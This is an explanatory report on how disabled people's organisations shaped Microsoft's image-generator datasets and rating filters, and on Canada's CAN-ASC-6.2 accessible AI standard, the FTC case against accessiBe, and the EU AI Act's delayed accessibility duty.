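Microsoft worked for three months with Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa, which supports more than 3,000 blind and low-vision learners in Kenya, the Short Stature Society of Kenya, which has over 600 members, and Little People of America, which has over 7,500. Each organisation chose a project lead, who spent three days a week on the work. The leads went through these steps:

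1. Choose about ten pictures that represent the community well, and explain why.
2. Arrange the most important themes as a magazine, with a cover and feature pages.
3. Show the themes to members and revise them.
4. Collect 400 photographs, sort them by theme, explain why each is good and mark up to five people or objects that matter in it.
5. Rate about 300 AI-generated pictures from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

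Thieme and colleagues asked about good pictures so that the leads would not have to spend months looking at insulting ones. The blind trust's lead wanted pictures of people using their equipment, with their hands correctly placed on the Braille device, preferably among sighted classmates. The Short Stature Society chose footballers and people in leading professional roles, to counter the belief that short people can't compete or take charge. Little People of America put more emphasis on family, friendship and ordinary jobs. The two dwarfism organisations also preferred different names for their members, with the Kenyan one choosing "people of short stature" and the American one "people with dwarfism".

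Members of the same organisation also disagreed. At a workshop held for the blind people's trust, participants from Nairobi worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but also that leaving such pictures out would be unfair to rural people. The lead had assumed that blind people didn't farm, but when he went to ask rural members, he met many blind farmers and added farming as a theme. An organisation can know its community far better than Microsoft does and still have much to learn about it.

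The lead from Little People of America wanted some images to show strangers staring at people with dwarfism, because this happens in real life. A generator trained only on images of pride and achievement might leave out such experiences, much as the chatbots did when they wrote cheerful posts in the voices of disabled people.

The leads noticed problems that a simple check would have missed. One AI-generated picture showed a student of short stature on a stepping stool at a blackboard. A program that only checked for a stool would have passed it, but the Short Stature Society's lead rated it "bad", partly because the student looked like a small child and partly because she could easily have fallen off the stool. The stools that members use fold up and have a second step.

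Consent was hardest to get for photographs of groups and children. The blind trust left out photographs that included strangers and worked through schools to get permission from children's guardians. Little People of America asked adults to donate pictures from their childhoods, so that the people pictured could consent for themselves.

### Whether the pictures improved

No one has yet shown that the project improves any image generator. Thieme and colleagues leave that to future work, and the researchers in the later study trained a filter instead. They trained a separate copy of Phi-4, a Microsoft model that takes both pictures and text as input, on each lead's ratings. They then tested the copies on new pictures made from 40 short prompts per community, such as "a blind person cooking".

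They measured success partly by whether a filter put pictures in the same order as the lead did, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| Agreement with the project lead (τ) | Blind trust | Short Stature Society | Little People of America |
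|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 before training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| LLaVAScore, the best existing measure overall | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 trained on the lead's ratings | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.50 means the filter and the lead agreed on about 75% of pairs, and 0.22 means about 61%, where chance would give 50%. Training clearly helped. The advantage over LLaVAScore, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt, is less certain. It appeared in all three communities, but none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

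Each filter learned from one person's ratings. The leads had consulted their members first, which gave them some authority to speak for others, but as with the raters who disagreed about pity, another member might have scored the pictures differently, and so might the same person on another day. When the blind trust's lead rated some pictures again six months later, the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54, which counts near misses as partial agreement. The filter's ratings agreed with the lead's at only 0.24, so the filter could improve a lot, though it would be unrealistic to expect a perfect match.

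The filter was still useful. Before training, Phi-4 let through 95–100% of the pictures that the leads considered bad. The trained versions let through 20–50% of them and kept 69–90% of the good ones. If a generator draws 60 good pictures and 40 bad ones, a filter that keeps 80% of the good and 35% of the bad leaves 48 good and 14 bad, so the share of bad pictures falls from 40% to about 23%.

But the filter doesn't make the generator any better at drawing. If all the generator's pictures of a blind farmer are bad, the filter can only reject them. The researchers tried to remove the most offensive pictures by hand before the leads saw them. This was considerate, but it means nobody knows how well the filter catches pointy ears. A company would need another check for those.

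### Writing a licence

The organisations also had to decide who else could use their photographs. Choksi and colleagues taught the leads about copyright in a 90-minute webinar, then helped each of them write a licence using a worksheet. The leads started from one of two standard Creative Commons licences, either CC0, which lets anyone do anything with the material, or CC BY-SA, which requires users to credit the owner and share any altered version on the same terms. They then added their own clauses on credit, permitted uses, forbidden uses and the values that users should respect.

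All three chose CC BY-SA because they thought it gave them more control. The blind trust's lead welcomed research, AI training and work on accessibility, but banned altering the pictures. He might have accepted some use in newspapers but opposed sharing on social media, especially pictures of children. The Short Stature Society allowed more uses, including media and education, and was considering some commercial ones, but it banned surveillance, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify the people shown. Little People of America banned use in the media and by for-profit organisations, and specifically named the pharmaceutical and entertainment industries.

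The ban on entertainment has a long history. In a letter to its advocates, Little People of America condemns wrestling shows that present people with dwarfism as caricatures. Its lead said that it had also "always stood firm" against the use of its materials to market treatments for dwarfism. However, an essay published by Rooted in Rights criticises the organisation's board for taking conference sponsorship from companies that were developing such treatments. Accepting a company's money is different from lending it members' photographs, but members evidently disagree about which dealings with drug companies are acceptable. The ban also covers medical research, which some people with dwarfism may want for the reasons Crow gave when she wrote about pain.

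Some of these clauses contradict the licence they modify. CC BY-SA permits people to alter the material and use it commercially, so a company that did either could cite the standard text in its defence. Creative Commons has ready-made terms that prohibit commercial use and altered versions, but the worksheet didn't offer a licence that included them. A better worksheet could have put the leads' clear wishes into a consistent document.

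The dataset card for Little People of America's *LPA-In-AI*, in a version from late 2025, lists a different licence, CC BY-ND, which forbids sharing altered versions. According to the card, this licence also rules out pharmaceutical and entertainment uses, although the standard text doesn't mention either industry. The organisation probably protected the photographs much better by not releasing them. Only Microsoft's project could use them, and anyone else had to apply to the board. The drawback is that other companies can't use the photographs to improve their own generators.

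### Who can stop a misuse

The blind trust's lead asked whether the licence terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would follow them, and whether his organisation or Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, would have to check. The lead from Little People of America was somewhat reassured by the thought that Hugging Face users are familiar with licences. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that a licence can't guarantee proper use, and want such websites to record who downloads data and help communities get misused material taken down.

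A licence is most likely to influence universities and large companies, which have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. It would do little to stop people like those behind the fake influencers, who were already taking videos without permission. It also depends on copyright, which often belongs to the photographer rather than the person in the picture. A woman who finds her face in an advertisement may have to rely on privacy law instead, possibly in another country.

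According to Microsoft, an organisation can remove someone's photograph from its library if she changes her mind. Most people don't get this option when a company collects their pictures from the web. But removing the photograph doesn't delete copies that others have downloaded or undo its effect on models already trained on it.

### How much power moved

Microsoft found the organisations through its own contacts and an international charity, and paid them. It chose blindness and dwarfism because its reviewers had found a particularly high number of faults in pictures of these groups. Microsoft also chose the project's goal. The Short Stature Society's lead wanted her community included more broadly in technology, such as in product design, but the contract was for 400 annotated photographs. Everyone on the research team worked for Microsoft and lived in a Western country, though three had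 lived experience of disability.

Within those limits, the organisations defined good representation, chose the words for their own members and decided whom to consult. Under the contracts, they were asked to make the finished datasets open, but Little People of America was able to keep its dataset closed, at least at first. Its lead called the project "a life changing opportunity" and said that disabled people were used to others deciding things for them. She was speaking to the people who ran the project, but she had a concrete reason for her praise. When members asked who would choose the words describing their photographs, she could tell them that she would.

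The organisations had no say in whether Microsoft uses the results. Microsoft says the libraries "could" help train future models, which does not commit it to using them. If Microsoft's next image generator still draws pointy ears, Little People of America can complain, as it could before it collected 400 photographs.

It also matters who counts as a community's representative. *About Dear AI*, by the artificial limb maker Ottobock, describes two datasets about limb difference made with the same Microsoft tool, and invokes the disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us". People with limb differences chose and annotated the pictures, but the company has a commercial interest in how the public sees prostheses. Someone who prefers not to wear one might want an organisation without that interest to run the project.

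Disability justice would ask for much more than this, starting with disabled people deciding whether image generators are worth their time. Researchers have also proposed data trusts and cooperatives, in which a trustee or the members themselves control the data. These could give communities more power, but they need lawyers, money and staff, which the three organisations are short of. With help, the organisations can write a licence in an afternoon. Each filter needed only about 300 ratings and less than three and a half hours of training on a single chip, and it can check pictures from a generator whose maker won't let outsiders change it.

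A filter that removes half or more of the bad images is useful to a Kenyan charity that wants a decent picture of a blind teacher for a leaflet next week. Waiting for a cooperative would not get it a better picture. But the charity can benefit only if somebody puts the filter into a product, and so far Microsoft has reported only a test. The contracts would be a good place for Microsoft to promise to test each new generator with the communities' filters, publish the results and pay for a lawyer when someone misuses a photograph. The organisations would not need to own an AI company for any of this, and they could easily tell whether Microsoft had kept its promises.

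## Canada's standard for accessible and equitable AI

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), also known as CAN-ASC-6.2, is a national standard that any organisation can follow when it builds, buys or uses AI. It is broader than Microsoft's project, which gave three organisations some control over their own photographs under contracts with one company. The standard turns many of the critics' demands into numbered requirements.

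### Who wrote it and whom it binds

Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal government body, published the standard on 3 December 2025. Compliance is voluntary. The agency cannot enforce its standards, and according to *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, no other Canadian authority can enforce this one. The agency can recommend its standards to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, and a law or a contract could make this one binding. Until then, "shall" in the text marks what an organisation must do to claim compliance.

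The Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto prepared the draft standard, according to its *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*. A 17-person committee chaired by the centre's director, Jutta Treviranus, then developed the final version. Treviranus had warned about outliers after testing self-driving car models on footage of her friend. Other members came from universities, government, disability organisations and companies such as Adobe. Mondaq reports that the public could comment on the draft from 6 March to 5 May 2025.

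The agency has not said how many of the 17 members were disabled. It generally requires at least 30% of a committee's experts to be disabled, which would mean six people here. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, the official announcement, describes the members as "primarily people with disabilities and members of equity-deserving groups". But the agency counts women among these groups, so a committee of mostly non-disabled women would fit that description. Six disabled members could not outvote the other 11, although the agency's committees work by consensus. The agency's board has a disabled majority, which is closer to the principles of disability justice.

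### What an organisation has to do

Five groups of requirements correspond to problems that a bias test can miss:

| Requirement | What a bias test can miss | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people take part at every stage | The developers chose the wrong goal or measure | Compare the advice disabled people gave with what changed |
| Tools are accessible to the people who build AI and those who use it | People who can't finish a form are missing from the results | Ask disabled testers to do the task |
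| The organisation assesses harm to small groups and outliers | An average hides a few very bad results | Read the results for each group, and ask what happened about rare cases |
| People can choose an equivalent human alternative | Equal error rates don't help someone the system misjudges | Request the alternative unannounced and time the wait |
| People can contest a decision | A group statistic doesn't correct anyone's decision | Follow a sample of complaints to the end |

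The accessibility requirements are the easiest to check because they refer to EN 301 549, a detailed European technical standard that Canada has adopted unchanged. The requirements cover developers' tools as well as finished products. A blind engineer who can't use her company's data-labelling software can't correct the labels, even if her colleagues welcome her opinions in meetings.

The standard's rules on participation vary in strength. Some clauses require organisations only to "solicit input from" disabled people and encourage their involvement, which a company could do by running a survey and ignoring the results. Others require organisations to include disabled people in governance and decision-making, agree thresholds for unacceptable risk with national disability organisations, and pay the people who test a system. The Accessible Canada Act already includes the principle that disabled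 people must be involved in designing laws, policies and services. The standard spells out what this would mean for AI, but it is voluntary, so companies still have no legal duty to involve disabled people in their AI projects.

The committee largely adopted Treviranus's position on outliers. It uses "statistical discrimination" for the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and says proportional representation in the data can't fix it. The definition goes too far in calling such reasoning inaccurate or wrong for anyone who is not average, as the gains in speech recognition showed. The standard still requires organisations to prevent underrepresentation in their data, report results for disabled people separately, and provide an alternative for people whom the data still doesn't fit.

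An organisation must not delay preventing serious or irreversible harm just because it lacks firm numbers. Under this rule, an employer whose interview software could not understand a speech-generating device would have to act at once, without waiting for 14 rejections.

Organisations must also consider harms that build up from many minor decisions. Suppose automated systems make 20 small decisions about a woman in a year, such as whether to block a payment. If each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, she has an 18% chance of at least one mistake. If each has a 5% chance of going wrong because she is unusual, the chance is much higher:

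1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

No single AI system would look very dangerous, and each organisation sees only its own decisions. The committee therefore proposes a shared public monitoring system, which has not yet been built, to which organisations would report.

Whether a dataset is suitable depends on its use. The standard gives the example of 100,000 face recordings, over 90% of them from people without disabilities. An airline could use them for software that helps staff check passports, provided a person could identify any traveller just as quickly. A landlord should not use them to control entry where there is no other way in. A test of the model's accuracy would give the same figure for both uses.

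The human alternative is a decision made either without AI or with AI that a person supervises and verifies. Organisations must offer this alternative to everyone the decision affects, so nobody has to disclose a disability to get it. They must also keep staff who know enough about disability to decide well. The standard's definition of an equivalent alternative requires equal timeliness, but a later clause requires only "reasonable" timeliness, which a company could use to defend a long queue.

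### A benefits chatbot, step by step

Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot to tell people whether they qualify for an invented disability benefit. If it followed the standard, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Give notice.** The agency announces its intention in its accessibility plan and sends the notice to national disability organisations.
2. **Check the data.** The vendor trained the chatbot on transcripts of phone calls, which include few questions from Deaf people. Disabled advisers point this out, and the vendor adds written enquiries.
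3. **Test before buying.** The agency pays disabled people to try the chatbot. A blind tester's screen reader doesn't announce new replies, and a man who types slowly loses his answers when the session times out. Neutral experts confirm that the vendor has corrected both faults before the agency signs a contract.
4. **Assess harm.** The chatbot misinforms 2% of testers overall, but three of the eight whose conditions fluctuate. It had asked what they could do today. Eight people are too few for a reliable rate, but the vendor rewrites the question anyway.
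5. **Offer a choice.** The first screen lets everyone choose the chatbot, a person, or the chatbot with a person checking its answer.
6. **Hear challenges.** A woman who has spent months in hospital enters the hospital's address. The chatbot decides that she lives in an institution and doesn't qualify. She contests this, and an official who understands long hospital stays reverses the decision.
7. **Record and correct.** With her consent, the agency describes the mistake anonymously in a public registry of harms. If the chatbot no longer treats disabled people equitably, the agency must suspend it until the vendor has corrected the problem.

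A bias test might have caught the fault in step 4 if the agency had tested enough people with fluctuating conditions. It would probably have missed the timeout, because the man would never have reached a result. It also would not have helped the woman in hospital, whose case nobody had thought of.

Steps 6 and 7 also have weaknesses. The standard says people must be able to contest decisions anonymously, but an official can't reverse a decision without knowing who it affects. A representative could act for that person, or the person could report the fault anonymously, though an anonymous report wouldn't reopen their own case. The registry may also be misleading, since an agency with an easy complaints process will record more harms than one whose complaints form doesn't work with a screen reader.

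If the benefit's rules did exclude everyone in hospital, the official would have had to refuse her too, as with the Australian care budgets.

### The automated shortcut that accessiBe sold

Testing with disabled people costs money, and some companies have sold software as a way to avoid it. The company accessiBe offered a plug-in, accessWidget, which it said could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international technical criteria for accessible websites. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement promising compliance "in 48 hours for only $490 per year".

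In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of deceiving customers. According to the complaint, which Fredrikson quotes, accessWidget sometimes failed to make basic parts of websites accessible, including menus, headings, tables and images. A blind person using a screen reader can jump from heading to heading, but if the software doesn't recognise the headings, she may have to listen to most of a page to find the opening hours. People had also continued to sue over inaccessible websites that used the product, and Fredrikson counts scores of companies among the defendants.

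The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had disguised paid articles and reviews as independent opinions. The final order, which the FTC approved later in 2025, requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and prohibits misleading claims, including claims that its AI can make any website comply with WCAG.

The $1 million is what about 2,000 customers would pay for a year at the advertised price. The FTC may use it for refunds, presumably to the businesses that bought the plug-in. Blind people who couldn't use those businesses' websites would get none of it, because the case was about false advertising.

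Automated tools can still help, for instance by finding images without descriptions. But a business that had followed the Canadian standard would have paid disabled people to test the website, and a blind tester would probably have noticed the missing headings within minutes.

The case also suggests how a voluntary standard could gain some force. If a company advertises that its chatbot complies with CAN-ASC-6.2 when it doesn't, a consumer protection agency might treat that as deception too. This would work best for requirements that refer to precise technical criteria. It would be much harder to prove that a company had lied about encouraging disabled people's involvement.

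### The European duty and its delay

The European Union has chosen a narrower but legally binding duty. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the strictest rules on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, lending and public benefits. The European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations, objected in *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022) that the draft had no mandatory accessibility requirements. Article 16 of the final Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI to make sure it meets the accessibility requirements of two existing EU directives, the European Accessibility Act and a directive on public bodies' websites and apps. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *EU AI Act* that this duty has received much less attention than others in the Act.

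In December 2026 the duty does not yet apply. It would have started for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Telling people about certain uses of AI | Generally 2 August 2026 |
| Accessibility of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 |
| Accessibility of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
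| Compliance of older high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

The first of these rules already requires some accessibility, since notices under Article 50 must meet applicable accessibility requirements. The delay doesn't suspend the two directives, which are separate laws. A public body whose benefits website is inaccessible may already be breaking one of them.

An older system in private use may be entirely exempt from the new duty. If a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling it after the deadline without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes.

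EU lawmakers justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards for companies to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards, on quality management. But this argument is weaker for the accessibility duty, which relies on directives that already exist, than for the Act's newer requirements.

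Once the duty applies, national authorities will be able to penalise companies that break it, which nobody can do under the Canadian standard. It is still much narrower. A hiring tool could satisfy it by working perfectly with screen readers, even if no disabled person had helped to design it. (Other parts of the Act deal with bias and human oversight.)

The same regulation now lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, including data about disability, without consent to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data won't work, and they must delete the data afterwards. The European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* (2026) warns that this risks "turning inclusion into extraction", because companies will largely judge for themselves what is necessary, and disabled people may supply valuable data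 without pay or control.

The forum's concern about who does the judging is reasonable, but auditors need such data, and they won't get it under the permission if applicants don't disclose their disabilities. The Canadian standard gives disabled people more say over their data. People who consented to its use may withdraw consent at any time, and organisations that use data without consent must involve disabled people in decisions about it.

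The forum's other main complaint is that the Act treats discrimination as a product defect and leaves enforcement to market surveillance authorities, whose expertise is mostly technical. Equality bodies could previously have used the Act to demand documents directly from companies, but now have to go through those authorities. The regulation requires the authorities to respond without undue delay and leaves equality bodies' powers under other laws intact. How well this works will depend largely on whether the authorities have enough staff to answer.

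### Cost, vagueness and adoption

The human alternative is probably the most expensive part of the Canadian standard. Suppose 10,000 people a month use the benefits chatbot, 15% of them ask for a person instead, and each conversation takes half an hour:

10,000 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 750 hours

The agency would need about six staff, each working 130 hours a month. If people had previously handled all 10,000 enquiries, the agency would still save 85% of their time. A small charity with 50 enquiries a month would save much less and might reasonably decide not to use a chatbot.

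Consultation also takes up disability organisations' time. The standard requires notice of every AI system, including those that don't directly affect disabled people. If 200 organisations each announced ten systems a year, a disability group with one policy officer would receive about nine notices every working day. The officer could not read them properly, yet each organisation could truthfully report that it had sought the officer's views. The standard requires payment for testing and impact assessments, but does not clearly require payment for answering notices. Limiting the notices to systems that affect people, and paying for replies, would probably produce better advice.

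The committee made the standard imprecise on purpose. It argued that exact specifications could not cover the variety of disabled people or keep up with changes in AI, and more technical guidance is due to follow. This approach is sensible for outliers, but some clauses are so weak that almost anyone could meet them, such as the duty to "make efforts" towards equitable benefits. Others are so strict that probably nobody could meet them, such as the duty on organisations to ensure that AI systems never repeat stereotypes about disabled people, which no chatbot developer could honestly guarantee.

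A year after publication, no organisation appears to have shown publicly that it complies with the whole standard. The agency says organisations may use it "in whole or in part", so a company could adopt the rules on accessible websites but not the one on providing a human alternative. Some may be using parts of it without saying so.

Governments could speed up adoption of the standard without a new law by writing its purchasing rules into their contracts. The rules require neutral experts to check a system before an organisation buys it, and let the buyer end the contract if the system stops being accessible or equitable. A vendor that ignored a blind tester's complaint could therefore lose the sale.
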